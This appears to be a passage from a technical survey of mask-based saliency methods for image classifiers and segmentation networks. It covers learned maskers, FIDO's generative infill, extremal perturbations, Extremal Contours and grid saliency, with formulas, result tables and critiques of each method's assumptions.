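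The masker is a U-Net, a network that shrinks an image to a coarse grid of features and then enlarges the grid, adding detail from earlier layers at each step. Its shrinking half is a ResNet-50 classifier trained on ImageNet, with its weights frozen. A learned vector for each class suppresses grid locations whose features don't match that class. Dabkowski and Gal trained a separate masker for each of three classifiers (AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50) on 250,000 images.

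When they always supplied the correct class during training, the masker learned to ignore the class and mark the dominant object. They therefore supplied a wrong class 30% of the time and applied only the area penalty in those cases, which made an empty mask the best output. They also varied the fill, because any fill can add evidence for a class. For example, a green patch may suggest grass and so raise the score for "giraffe". Half the time they used a blurred copy of the image as the fill, and otherwise they used a random colour with noise.

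For GoogLeNet, the masker's localisation error was 36.9%, against 43.1% for Fong and Vedaldi's masks. Dabkowski and Gal also proposed a measure that needs no human annotation. It crops the image to the tightest box around the mask, enlarges the crop to full size and runs the classifier on it:

$$s = \log \max(a, 0.05) - \log p$$

Here $a$ is the crop's share of the image and $p$ is the confidence in the class, so a lower score is better. The masker scored 0.318, the gradient 0.451, and the human-drawn boxes 0.284.

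These results don't show how closely the masks follow the classifier. Dabkowski and Gal acknowledged that the masker might have its own biases. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images, they trained one from random weights and still got readable masks, so the pretrained half isn't essential. But training with wrong classes creates a different bias. The penalty for a wrong class doesn't involve the classifier, so the masker learns to return an empty mask for any class that is absent from the image, however confident the classifier is in it. This makes it badly suited to explaining why a classifier predicted a class that wasn't there.

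### What a masker can do without

Phang, Park and Geras (2020), in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, tested which design choices improve such maskers. They changed one choice at a time and kept whichever option gave the lowest localisation error on 50,000 held-out images. Their masker is a small convolutional network whose input includes the activations of a ResNet-50 classifier but not a class.

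They ran most experiments twice, once with a fixed classifier and once, following a method by Zolna and colleagues, with a classifier that kept training on masked images. In the second setup, the masker trained against a pool of 30 saved versions of the classifier. A pattern that fools one version is less likely to fool all of them.

| Design | Localisation error, fixed classifier (%) | Localisation error, continually trained classifiers (%) |
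|---|---|---|
| Best single objective | 39.7 | 34.0 |
| Preservation and deletion together | 35.7 | 33.4 |
| Both objectives, earliest block of activations only | 48.2 | 71.9 |
| Both objectives, last two blocks only | 36.1 | 33.2 |
| Last two blocks, blurred fill | 36.2 | 34.2 |
| Last two blocks, better of two generated fills | 39.4 | 33.6 |

Combining the objectives improved results by 4 points with a fixed classifier but by less than 1 point with the pool. The best deletion objective maximised the entropy of the prediction instead of lowering the confidence in one class, so the remaining image left the classifier undecided between all classes. Blurred and generated fills did no better than zeros by this measure, and forcing the mask to be binary did not help. When trained on only ten images per class, the masker had an error of 38.5% on the official validation set, 2.7 points above that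 of the fully trained version.

The continually trained version looks for every region that some classifier could use, and Phang and colleagues warn that it may be inadequate for interpreting a specific one. It still scores better on their selection measure, since a mask that covers all possible evidence is likely to match the whole object. On the official validation set, it scored 35.8% and the fixed version 39.7%, where lower is better. Anyone who wants to understand one particular classifier still needs the fixed version, because the continually trained one provides information about objects in images.

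### Filling the hole with generated content

A blurred patch is unlike anything in the classifier's training data, so its effect on the score mixes the loss of evidence with the strangeness of the image. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, replaced the question "what if this region were blurred?" with "what if the classifier had not seen this region?". The ideal answer averages the classifier's output over everything that could plausibly have been there:

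$$p(c \mid x_{\setminus r}) = \mathbb{E}_{x_r \sim p(x_r \mid x_{\setminus r})}\big[\,p(c \mid x_{\setminus r}, x_r)\,\big]$$

Here $x_r$ is the content of the hidden region $r$ and $x_{\setminus r}$ is the rest of the image. The true distribution of $x_r$ is unknown, so Chang and colleagues approximated it with the Contextual Attention GAN, a pretrained inpainting network that fills in the missing parts of an image from the visible parts.

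An inpainting network requires each pixel to be marked as either missing or present, and a mask value of 0.4 does neither. The FIDO method therefore learns a probability $\theta_u$ for each pixel $u$ instead of a mask value. At each step it draws a batch of binary masks $z$ in which pixel $u$ is 1 with probability $\theta_u$, fills the zeros with generated content, measures the classifier's score and adjusts $\theta$. Because a random draw has no derivative, FIDO uses a smooth approximation of the draw to compute the gradient. All probabilities start at 0.5, and one image takes about a minute.

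For preservation, the loss is

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \theta}\big[-s_c(\phi(x,z)) + \lambda \|z\|_1\big]$$

where $\phi(x,z)$ is the filled image and $s_c = \log p_c - \log(1-p_c)$ measures confidence on an unbounded scale. (The paper prints the area penalties for preservation and deletion the wrong way round: under its own definition of $z$, they would reward keeping everything in the first case and deleting everything in the second.)

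Chang and colleagues saw more artifacts with deletion than with preservation, the opposite of Fong and Vedaldi's judgement. They argued that a deletion mask can succeed by raising the score of any of the 999 other classes, which gives the optimiser many ways to meet its objective through artifacts, while a preservation mask has to raise the score of one particular class. Both groups compared pictures by eye and used different classifiers and fills, so the disagreement remains open.

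The generated fill seems to reduce artifacts. Chang and colleagues measured how much of each map lay outside the annotated object on 1,971 ImageNet images, and the share was lowest with the inpainting network. They also replaced pixels with generated content in order of importance, and FIDO's maps needed the fewest replacements to lower the score by a given amount. This second test favours those maps because it uses the same network that produced them. But FIDO with two weaker generative fills, which did not have this advantage, also beat the blur, noise and average-colour versions.

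A generated fill doesn't remove the need for other safeguards. FIDO still learns a coarse 56 by 56 grid of probabilities and uses a total variation penalty, without which small artifacts appeared even with the generated fill. Adding the inpainting network to the 2017 method didn't work well, because the continuous mask first had to be converted to a binary one, and the localisation error ranged from 57.5% to 90.2% depending on the threshold.

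FIDO's maps are also poor at locating objects. The localisation error with the inpainting network was 57.0%, worse than with blur (51.6%) and close to the 59.7% for a box around the entire image. Yet the same maps scored −0.021 on Dabkowski and Gal's crop-based measure, the best of all the methods compared. Chang and colleagues argue that the maps mark small pieces of relevant context, such as part of the net around a fish, which count as mistakes in a localisation test.

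### What the generator adds

When a generator fills the masked region, the saliency map depends on the generator as well as the classifier. Suppose a classifier recognises a bird only by its wing, with a confidence of 0.9 when the wing is visible and 0.1 when it isn't. If a mask hides the wing and the generator restores it from the rest of the body in nine out of ten samples, the average confidence is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. This is only 0.08 lower than with the original wing, so the map shows the wing as unimportant even though the classifier relies on it completely.

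This result correctly measures what the formula defines, which is how much the hidden region adds to what the rest of the image already implies, but it doesn't show which pixels the classifier used. In preservation, a small kept fragment may likewise look sufficient because the generator completed the object around it. A generator that has rarely seen a type of object will neither restore it when it is hidden nor complete it from a fragment, so the maps can differ between classes for reasons unrelated to the classifier.

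Chang and colleagues accept that the generator's quality limits their method, and they expect this limit to shrink as generators improve. Better generators will produce fewer unnatural images, but they will also restore hidden evidence more reliably, which makes the problem with the wing worse. Phang and colleagues also point out that the public version of the inpainting network was trained only on rectangular holes, whereas FIDO uses it to fill scattered ones.

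### Fixing the area in advance

Extremal perturbations, which Fong and colleagues introduced in 2019, keep the blur but change how the optimiser limits the mask. The 2017 loss adds up score, area and smoothness, which have no common unit, and the network's decisions don't determine how to weight score against area. For example, if the loss uses the score before the softmax, doubling every score in the network would leave its predicted labels the same but change the mask in the same way as halving both penalty weights.

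Fong and colleagues therefore took area and smoothness out of the trade-off. The user chooses the fraction $a$ of the image to keep, and the optimiser looks for the best mask of that size within a set $\mathcal{M}$ of smooth masks:

$$m_a = \underset{m \in \mathcal{M},\; \|m\|_1 = a|\Omega|}{\operatorname{argmax}} \; \Phi(m \otimes x)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the model's score, $m \otimes x$ is the image blurred outside the mask, and $|\Omega|$ is the number of pixels. The deletion version minimises $\Phi((1-m)\otimes x)$. A hybrid maximises $\Phi(m \otimes x) - \Phi((1-m)\otimes x)$, combining the two aims as Dabkowski and Gal do.

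Fixing the sum of the mask values isn't enough on its own. With ten pixels and a target area of 20%, the sum should be 2, and a mask of ten values of 0.2 satisfies this without selecting anything. So the method sorts the mask values from smallest to largest and compares them with a reference $r_a$ that contains only zeros and ones in the right proportion:

$$R_a(m) = \|\operatorname{vecsort}(m) - r_a\|^2$$

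For the ten pixels, the reference is eight zeros followed by two ones. The uniform mask has a loss of $8 \times 0.2^2 + 2 \times 0.8^2 = 1.60$. A mask whose sorted values are 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 has a loss of

$$0.1^2 + 0.1^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.4^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.37$$

even though its sum is 2.5 and therefore too large. Only a mask with exactly two ones and eight zeros reaches 0. Gradient descent on this loss raises the 0.7 and the 0.9 and lowers the rest, so it pushes the mask towards 0 and 1.

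The area loss doesn't depend on where the two ones are. If the class score improves when the pixel at 0.4 grows, that pixel can overtake the one at 0.7, and the area loss then raises it and lowers the one it overtook. Sorting still allows gradient-based optimization because, as Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi explain in *Supplementary Materials for “Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks”*, the backward pass returns the gradient of each sorted value to the pixel it came from.

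The optimiser maximises $\Phi(m \otimes x) - \lambda R_a(m)$. This objective again includes a weight, but here $\lambda$ is meant to enforce the area constraint almost exactly, which any sufficiently large value should do. It starts at 300 and doubles after one third and two thirds of the 1,600 steps. A small area loss always remains because a smooth mask must pass through values between 0 and 1 at its edges. Longer edges increase this loss, so the objective favours compact masks.

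### Smooth masks that still reach 1

To make masks smooth, the 2017 method blurred them, which also weakened them. Take a row of mask values 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 and a kernel with the value 1 at its centre and 0.5 on either side. Ordinary smoothing divides by the kernel's sum of 2 and returns 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0, so no pixel is fully kept any more. Max-convolution takes the largest weighted value instead of the average:

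$$m(u) = \max_{v} \; k(u-v)\,\bar m(v)$$

For the same row this gives 0, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0. Fong and colleagues prove two properties for kernels whose maximum value is 1, at the centre. The result is never below the original mask $\bar m$, so a pixel at 1 stays at 1. It also never changes more steeply than the kernel, so every mask is guaranteed a minimum smoothness without a penalty.

A maximum passes its gradient only to the single largest entry, which makes optimisation slow. The implementation therefore uses a weighted average that favours large values:

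$$\operatorname{smax}_{T} f = \frac{\sum_u f(u)\, e^{f(u)/T}}{\sum_u e^{f(u)/T}}$$

This is close to the maximum when the temperature $T$ is low and close to the mean when it is high. At the published setting of $1/T \approx 20$, the values 1 and 0.9 give 0.988, and both receive some gradient. The two proofs are for the true maximum, so the guarantees hold only approximately in practice.

As in 2017, the optimiser adjusts a mask of lower resolution than the image. Each of its cells spreads into a disc that is flat in the middle and fades at the rim. (The printed kernel, $\exp(\max\{0, z-1\}^2/4)$, lacks a minus sign and would grow with distance.)

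As before, each mask value sets the width of the blur at its pixel. Recomputing the blur for every pixel at each of the 1,600 steps would take a lot of computation, so the method prepares a pyramid of progressively blurred copies once and interpolates between them. If the copies have blur widths of 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 pixels, a mask value of 0.6 gives a width of 8, and the pixel takes 40% of its colour from the copy at 5 and 60% from the copy at 10.

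### The smallest area that is enough

To find how much of the image the model needs, Fong and colleagues optimised a separate mask for each of six areas: 5, 10, 20, 40, 60 and 80% of the image. The extremal perturbation is the mask with the smallest area that reaches a chosen score $\Phi_0$:

$$a^* = \min\{a : \Phi(m_a \otimes x) \ge \Phi_0\}$$

They set $\Phi_0$ to the score of the intact image. Part of the image can reach this score because hiding the background can increase it. For one image of a porcupine, keeping about 15% of the image gave a higher score than keeping all of it.

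Fong and colleagues write that their constraints let them "remove all tunable hyper-parameters from the optimization problem". The constraints do remove the two weights they criticised, but a user still has to choose the type and maximum strength of the perturbation, the size and shape of the kernel, the temperature, the threshold $\Phi_0$ and the list of areas. Facebook Research's *Source code for torchray.attribution.extremal_perturbation* also stores the number of pyramid levels as a setting. The threshold alone can change which area is selected. If the intact image scores 15 and the masks with areas of 5, 10 and 20% score 9, 13 and 16, the smallest sufficient area is 20% with a threshold of 15, but 10% with a threshold of 12, which is 80% of the intact score.

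Some of these settings are at least easier to justify than a penalty weight. For example, "the smallest region that maintains 80% of the score" means the same thing for every image, while "$\lambda = 0.001$" does not. Blur strength and kernel size have no such natural meaning.

The paper also claims that no smaller mask produces an equally large response. If so, one mask would describe a whole family of perturbations, because every smaller one would fail. But the claim applies only to masks in the smooth family, so scattered pixels with a smaller total area might suffice. It also assumes that the optimiser found the best mask at each area, which gradient descent on a deep network can't guarantee. Finally, the search tries only six areas. If it returns a 20% mask, the best 10% mask fell short, but a 12% mask might have been enough.

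Fong and colleagues ran one experiment that bears on whether the untested areas matter. They found that, for areas below $a^*$, the score always rises with the area in 98.45% of ImageNet validation images. If they used the same six areas, the check was easy to pass, because an image with an $a^*$ of 5 or 10% has at most one smaller area and so nothing to compare. The supplementary materials print $a^*$ for 58 of the first validation images. Of these, 20 have an $a^*$ of 5 or 10%, and another 27 have an $a^*$ of 20%, which allows only one comparison, between 5 and 10%.

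### Pointing and randomised weights

Extremal perturbations did much better against rival methods in the pointing game than the 2017 masks had. Fong and colleagues used 4,952 images from PASCAL VOC, a standard set of photographs with 20 object classes, and about 50,000 from COCO. The table gives the percentage of hits on all images and on the difficult subset. RISE averages thousands of random masks, weighting each by the score it produces.

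| Method | VGG16, VOC | VGG16, COCO | ResNet50, VOC | ResNet50, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the image | 69.6 / 42.4 | 27.8 / 19.5 | 69.6 / 42.4 | 27.8 / 19.5 |
| Gradient | 76.3 / 56.9 | 37.7 / 31.4 | 72.3 / 56.8 | 35.0 / 29.4 |
| Contrastive excitation backpropagation | 79.9 / 66.5 | 49.7 / 44.3 | 90.7 / 82.1 | 58.5 / 53.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 86.6 / 74.0 | 54.2 / 49.0 | 90.4 / 82.3 | 57.3 / 52.3 |
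| RISE | 86.9 / 75.1 | 50.8 / 45.3 | 86.4 / 78.8 | 54.7 / 50.0 |
| Extremal perturbations | 88.0 / 76.1 | 51.5 / 45.9 | 88.9 / 78.7 | 56.5 / 51.5 |

They come first only for VGG16 on VOC. Grad-CAM, which needs a single backward pass, beats them in the other three columns.

The result also comes from a combination of masks rather than a single extremal mask. A nearly binary mask has no single highest point, so for each class the researchers added up masks of four areas and smoothed the sum. They chose areas of 2.5 to 20% for VOC and 1.8 to 10% for COCO, whose objects are smaller. This choice relies on knowing the typical object size in each dataset, information the 2017 method did not use when pointing.

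The second evaluation used Adebayo and colleagues' sanity check, which replaces a network's learned weights with random ones to see whether the saliency map changes. A map that stays the same can't depend on what the network learned. Fong and colleagues progressively randomised VGG16's layers, starting from the output, and in a separate series randomised one layer at a time. They used the hybrid objective instead of the preservation objective of their other experiments, and judged the masks by eye on pictures of a junco (a small bird), corn and an Irish terrier.

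When the layers were randomised starting from the output, the masks still resembled the originals after all three fully connected layers had been randomised, and looked random only once the process reached the fourth or fifth group of convolutional layers. By then the network could no longer classify anything. The explanation in the supplementary materials is that the optimiser maximises whichever output is most active, and this output is now a random mixture of convolutional features that still respond to objects. So the masks do depend on learned weights, but a neat mask over the bird can appear without any learned link between those features and the label "junco".

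Fong and colleagues compared their masks with those from 2017. They reported that the older masks always formed one connected region, while the new ones could pick out several animals separately. The comparison used VGG16 for the new masks and GoogLeNet for the old, so some of the difference may come from the network.

The area loss also works on network channels instead of pixels. In one experiment, the mask had one value for each of the 528 channels in a middle layer of GoogLeNet, and the optimiser kept a fixed number of them. A single channel was enough to reach the full class score for one picture of a banana, while a picture of a fireboat needed 100. The numbers may be this low because removing a channel also removes any evidence it carried against the class. To show what the chosen channels respond to, Fong and colleagues generated images that activate them.

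### Replacing pixels with a contour

Even a smooth mask has hundreds of free values. Karimzadeh, Alonso and colleagues (2025), in *Extremal Contours*, describe the mask by its outline instead. The outline has a centre, and its distance from the centre varies with the angle $\theta$ as a sum of waves:

$$\hat r(\theta) = r_0 + \bar s \tanh\Big(\operatorname{Re} \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k e^{ik\theta}\Big)$$

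When every $w_k$ is 0, the outline is a circle of radius $r_0$. The term for $k=1$ makes it lopsided, $k=2$ stretches it, and higher terms add finer bumps. The factor $\bar s$ keeps the radius within fixed limits. The mask has $2K + 3$ parameters (two for the centre, one for $r_0$ and two for each $w_k$), or 13 at the usual $K = 5$, compared with 784 for the 2017 mask.

A pixel at distance $\rho$ from the centre receives the mask value

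$$m = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(\tau[\rho - \hat r(\theta)])}$$

The paper prints the difference in the exponent with the opposite sign, which would make the inside 0. The sharpness $\tau$ grows from 1 to 100 during optimisation. When $\tau = 1$, a circle of radius 0.5 has a mask value of 0.62 at its centre and 0.38 at a distance of 1 from the centre, so the whole image influences the gradient and the contour can move to a distant object. When $\tau = 100$, a pixel 0.05 inside the outline has a value of 0.993.

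The loss compares embeddings, the vectors of features that a network computes before its final prediction. It falls when the kept region's embedding points in the same direction as the full image's and the remainder's embedding does not. Two other terms penalise area and high-frequency waves. The area weight rises automatically as the kept region's embedding approaches the original, so the contour shrinks only once it contains enough of the image to produce a similar embedding.

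Using a contour makes Karimzadeh and colleagues' masks more stable. A contour can't produce swirls or specks scattered across the sky, and contours started from nine different places in an image all converged on the same object. They evaluated the method on 100 ImageNet and 100 COCO images with a supervised ResNet-50 and with DINO, a vision transformer trained without labels. The table shows relevance mass, the share of a map's total relevance that falls inside the human annotation, with 95% confidence intervals.

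| Images and model | Extremal perturbations | Extremal Contours |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.806 (0.738–0.874) | 0.779 (0.706–0.852) |
| ImageNet, DINO | 0.758 (0.683–0.833) | 0.814 (0.745–0.883) |
| COCO, ResNet-50 | 0.514 (0.443–0.585) | 0.602 (0.537–0.666) |
| COCO, DINO | 0.538 (0.469–0.608) | 0.652 (0.586–0.718) |

The contours do best in three of four cases, but the intervals overlap each time, and the measure rewards agreement with the object rather than with the model. The evidence on faithfulness is weaker still. For DINO on ImageNet, the paper reports a faithfulness correlation of 0.045 in its main results and presents it as a strength, but its appendix gives −0.033 for the same case, with an interval from −0.118 to 0.051. Given that interval, neither figure is distinguishable from zero. Despite having few parameters, the method is also slower than extremal perturbations,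 averaging 8.6 seconds per image against 6.1.

These contours can't represent every explanation. Every straight line from the centre crosses the outline exactly once, so the region can't have a hole or a deep notch. If a classifier recognises a plate by its rim, a contour around the rim also encloses the food. Long, thin objects fit badly because the penalties favour round shapes. Separate pieces of evidence need separate contours, and the user must set the number of contours in advance. The published loss also doesn't depend on a chosen class, so it can't produce separate contours for a cat and a dog in the same photograph, although Karimzadeh and colleagues note that users can substitute another loss.

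They expect segmentation to be harder than classification and leave open which loss would suit it. The mask's shape would also be an obstacle. A car's context is the road, kerb and traffic around it, and a single contour of this kind cannot enclose that whole surrounding region without enclosing the car too.

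## Grid saliency: learned masks for semantic segmentation (2019)

A segmentation already shows where each object is, so a saliency map for it can seem redundant. In *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*, Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2022) noted that heatmaps for segmentation models often look like the predicted segmentation and add little insight when the model uses no context. In *MiSuRe is all you need to explain your image segmentation*, Hasany, Mériaudeau and Petitjean (2024) suggest that one reason saliency research has paid less attention to segmentation than to classification may be an assumption that the map "would simply be the individual objects themselves".

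An outline around a car doesn't explain why the model labelled it "car", and the reason can lie outside the outline. In 2019, Hoyer and colleagues showed this with a COCO photograph of a cow on a road. The model labelled the cow "horse", but when they removed everything around the animal, the model labelled it "cow". They attribute the mistake to training data in which horses appear on roads more often than cows. They give no counts to support this, but the edited image does show that the surroundings changed the label.

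Grid saliency adapts Fong and Vedaldi's preservation objective to segmentation. It searches for the smallest part of the context that the model needs to label an object as confidently as it did in the full image.

### From every output pixel to the context of one object

Let $p(x,m)$ be the image $x$ after masking with the mixing formula given earlier, where $a$ is the fill, and let $\circ$ stand for multiplication pixel by pixel. The most direct way to extend the preservation objective to segmentation is to compare the confidence for class $c$ before and after masking at every output pixel $u$, and to add up the losses:

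$$m^* = \underset{m}{\operatorname{argmin}} \; \lambda\|m\|_1 + \sum_u \max\{f_c(x)(u) - f_c(p(x,m))(u),\, 0\}$$

The sum is the preservation loss, and $\lambda\|m\|_1$ is the area penalty from 2017. This mask explains the class "car" everywhere in the image at once, so it mixes the evidence for different cars.

Hoyer and colleagues therefore restrict the preservation loss to the request region $R$:

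$$m^*_{\text{grid}} = \underset{m}{\operatorname{argmin}} \; \lambda\|m\|_1 + \frac{\sum_u R(u)\,\max\{f_c(x)(u) - f_c(p(x,m))(u),\, 0\}}{\sum_u R(u)}$$

The preservation loss is now the average confidence lost per pixel of the region, so it doesn't grow with the region's size. In one street scene with riders of different sizes, the salient context fell on the bicycles for every rider with the same settings.

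The most useful evidence for a car is usually the car itself, so a mask from this objective can still end up outlining the object. To get an explanation that consists only of context, they keep the object visible at all times. They start from $p(x,R)$, which shows the object on a plain background, and let the mask bring back parts of the surroundings:

$$p_{\text{context}}(x,R,m) = m \circ x + (1-m) \circ p(x,R)$$

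Inside the request region, $p(x,R)$ equals $x$, so the formula gives $m x + (1-m)x = x$ for any mask value. Outside the region, $p(x,R)$ equals the fill $a$, so the formula gives the usual mixture $m x + (1-m)a$.

The context saliency map minimises the previous objective with $p_{\text{context}}$ in place of $p$:

$$m^*_{\text{context}} = \underset{m}{\operatorname{argmin}} \; \lambda\|m\|_1 + \frac{\sum_u R(u)\,\max\{f_c(x)(u) - f_c(p_{\text{context}}(x,R,m))(u),\, 0\}}{\sum_u R(u)}$$

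Mask values on the object have no effect on the image but still add to the area penalty, so the optimiser sets them to zero. But the mask is a coarse grid, so a cell on the object's border covers part of the object and part of its surroundings.

Because the whole object stays visible, the map also cannot show which parts of the object the prediction depends on. A car's wheels might be enough for the label "car", but the rest of the car is never hidden to test this. Hasany and colleagues later let the mask cover the object as well, partly for this reason.

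### Why the penalty is one-sided

The maximum in the preservation loss penalises a drop in confidence but ignores a rise. If the model's confidence at a pixel is 0.90 on the original image, a masked image that lowers it to 0.85 adds 0.05 to the loss, while one that keeps it at 0.90 or raises it to 0.97 adds nothing. By contrast, the 2017 preservation objective rewards any increase in confidence, so its mask can grow to include content that makes the model more certain than it was about the original image.

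Penalising differences in both directions would cause a different problem. Suppose a model's confidence in "horse" is 0.90 on the original image, but 0.97 when a patch of grass is removed. A two-sided penalty would favour keeping the grass, because that returns the confidence to 0.90, and the map would then appear to show grass as evidence for "horse". With the one-sided penalty, the optimiser removes the grass. The drawback is that the map can never show evidence against a label, even if that evidence has a large effect.

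Taking the maximum at each pixel before averaging also prevents confidence gains at some pixels from offsetting drops at others. In the earlier four-pixel example, the mean confidence stayed at 0.7 although the fourth pixel's confidence fell from 0.5 to 0.1. The preservation loss does reflect that drop, with a value of $0.4/4 = 0.1$.

If the object alone is enough for the model to reach its original confidence, the preservation loss is zero without any context, so the best mask is empty. An empty preservation mask would leave a classifier with no image to classify, but grid saliency keeps the object in the image. Hoyer and colleagues therefore treat an empty mask as a valid result, which means the model can label the object without its context. They typically found such masks for large, clearly recognisable cars and pedestrians.

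An empty mask doesn't prove that the model makes no use of the context. A car's shape and the road under it may each be enough for the label "car", in which case the road could still determine the label when the car is hard to see. The context might also have lowered the model's confidence, an effect that the one-sided penalty doesn't measure. And unlike the photograph, the test image shows the object cut out along the edge of the request region, against a plain background, which may make an object that was hard to separate from its surroundings easier to recognise.

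### A bicycle, a road and the weight λ

An invented example shows how the area penalty selects context. A model labels a region "rider" with a confidence of 0.90. If the rider appears alone on a plain background, the confidence is 0.55. Restoring only the bicycle raises it to 0.88, restoring only the road raises it to 0.60, and restoring both raises it to 0.90. For simplicity, the bicycle and the road each take up one mask cell, which the mask either keeps or removes, and all pixels in the region have the same confidence.

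| Context kept | Confidence | Confidence lost | Total loss, λ = 0.05 | Total loss, λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Bicycle | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Road | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

At $\lambda = 0.05$, the best mask keeps only the bicycle. At $\lambda = 0.01$, it keeps both the bicycle and the road. Adding the road restores another 0.02 of confidence, so the best mask includes it only if a cell adds less than 0.02 to the loss. The bicycle stays in the map for any $\lambda$ below 0.33, so its presence is much less sensitive to the setting than the road's.

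The example also shows that $\lambda$ is the average confidence a cell has to restore to be worth keeping. This makes $\lambda$ easier to interpret than the 2017 weights, but its meaning still depends on the grid. If each cell were split into four, the bicycle would occupy four cells and add four times as much to the loss at the same $\lambda$.

Hoyer and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.05$ with a 4 by 4 mask for small synthetic images and $\lambda = 0.01$ with a 16 by 32 mask for street scenes. Confidences lie between 0 and 1, so an empty mask has a loss of at most 1. As the formula is written, a street-scene mask whose values add up to more than 100 would have a higher loss than an empty mask. The optimal mask can therefore keep at most the equivalent of 100 of the 512 cells, or about a fifth of the image, however much context the model uses.

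### Gradient maps for the same question

For comparison, Hoyer and colleagues adapted three gradient methods. They took the mean confidence $S(x,R,c)$ over the request region, computed its gradient with respect to the image, added up the absolute values over the colour channels, and set the result to zero inside the region:

$$M^{\text{VG}}_{\text{context}}(x,R,c) = (1-R) \circ \sum_{\text{channels}} \left|\frac{\partial S(x,R,c)}{\partial x}\right|$$

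VG ("vanilla gradient") is the plain gradient. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over 25 copies of the image with added noise, then takes absolute values. Integrated Gradients here uses 25 steps, starting from a black image. Its printed formula omits the usual final multiplication by the pixel values, so it measures average sensitivity along the path rather than each pixel's contribution to the output. All three maps are averaged over blocks of pixels to match the coarse grid of the learned mask.

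The learned mask measures the effect of removing the context while keeping the object. The gradient versions instead set the gradient map to zero on the object, which only hides part of the result.

### A benchmark with a planted bias

To check whether a map shows the context a model relies on, a researcher needs to know that context. This is hard to establish for photographs, so Hoyer and colleagues generated images in which they controlled it. Each 64-by-64-pixel image contains a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset, enlarged and filled with a texture. The upper and lower halves of the background have their own textures. The model must label every pixel as one of the ten digits or as background.

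In the unbiased version of the dataset, all 25 textures are equally likely to appear with any digit. In the biased versions, one digit always comes with a particular texture in a randomly chosen half of the background, upper or lower. This texture appears only with that digit if the bias is strong, but also with other digits if it is weak. Five bias textures and ten digits give 50 combinations, and each has a weakly and a strongly biased version with 50,000 training images and 1,000 test images.

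They then trained a U-Net on each version and first checked whether it had learned the bias, since a saliency map can't reveal a dependence that exists only in the data. On unbiased test images, the IoU for the biased digit dropped clearly, and more so after training with the strong bias, which showed that the models had learned to use the background. IoU also dropped for similar-looking digits. For example, a bias towards nine also made the model worse at segmenting fours.

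Two measures score the maps. Let $C$ mark the context, meaning everything outside the true digit, and let $C_{\text{bias}}$ mark the half of the background with the bias texture:

$$\text{CBD} = \frac{\sum_u C(u)\,m(u)}{\sum_u C(u)}, \qquad \text{CBL} = \frac{\sum_u C_{\text{bias}}(u)\,m(u)}{\sum_u C(u)\,m(u)}$$

Context bias detection (CBD) is the average saliency of the context. It should be high for the biased digit and low for the others. Context bias localisation (CBL) is the share of the context's saliency that lies in the biased half. If the context has 3,000 pixels and their mask values add up to 600, the CBD is 0.2. If 570 of that 600 comes from the biased half, the CBL is 0.95. A map that spreads its saliency evenly over both halves has a CBL of about 0.5.

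Grid saliency detected both strong and weak biases, with a clearly higher CBD for biased digits than for unbiased ones. It did so using only biased test images, which matters because unbiased real-world photographs are often impossible to collect. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad did not detect the bias reliably. Their CBD for the biased digit rose or fell depending on the texture, which Hoyer and colleagues attributed to these methods' sensitivity to fine patterns.

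Integrated Gradients gave detection results comparable to those of grid saliency, and they varied little with the texture, but its CBD was also high for unbiased digits. Using it would therefore require a threshold above which CBD indicates a bias, and choosing one is especially hard when the bias is weak.

The methods differed more clearly in localisation. Grid saliency had a CBL above 0.9 for both kinds of bias, while all three gradient methods were close to 0.5. Integrated Gradients did slightly better than chance, and the other two sometimes assigned more saliency to the wrong half, depending on the texture. The ranking stayed the same when the U-Net's backbone, the part that extracts image features, was ResNet18 or MobileNetv2 instead of VGG16.

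The CBL measure gives learned masks some advantage, because the optimiser, helped by a clipping step, removes weak responses that gradient maps keep. Suppose a map gives every cell in the biased half a value of 0.30 and every cell in the other half 0.15. It ranks all the cells correctly, yet its CBL is only 0.67. Setting values below 0.2 to zero would raise it to 1. A suitable threshold might therefore have improved the result for Integrated Gradients, whose maps put slightly more weight on the correct half, but it would not have helped maps that weighted both halves equally.

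The task is also easy in that the map only has to pick one of two large areas, whereas a bicycle under a distant rider takes up far less of the image. Still, the test provides stronger evidence than most tests from 2017, because the correct answer comes from a dependence that the researchers planted and confirmed rather than from a human outline of the object.

The benchmark also shows that the one-sided penalty misses context that counts against a prediction. In a model biased towards nine, the bias texture behind a four counts against "four" and lowers the IoU. The saliency maps for fours don't show this because the method searches only for context that supports the prediction.

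### Which context supports a label in street scenes

For real images, Hoyer and colleagues used DeepLabv3+ (a leading segmentation network at the time) with a MobileNetv2 backbone on the 500 Cityscapes validation images. They summarised the maps by class to find which classes of context the model relies on across many images.

For each image and requested class, they computed a context saliency map for all sufficiently large objects. They then summed the mask values of the salient pixels for each annotated class across all images, and divided each sum by the total to get that class's share. If the maps for "rider" contained only 100 bicycle pixels with a mask value of 0.9 and 120 road pixels with a value of 0.5, the sums would be 90 and 60, and the shares 60% and 40%.

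These shares need a baseline because some classes are common. Road is next to almost every car, so even a mask that selected nearby pixels at random would give it a large share. The researchers therefore enlarged the outlines of the predicted objects in all directions by a total of 400,000 pixels per image, about 19% of a Cityscapes image, and computed the class shares in this band. The more a class's share in the saliency maps exceeds its share in the band, the less proximity alone can explain the result.

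For riders, the saliency maps gave less weight than the baseline to road, vegetation and buildings, and much more to bicycles. For cars, they gave less weight to buildings and vegetation and concentrated on road, sidewalk and other cars. For bicycles, they gave more weight to sidewalk than to road. These differences seem sensible, but the evidence for some classes is limited. After exclusions, the results come from 249 images for cars, but only 39 for riders and 16 for motorcycles.

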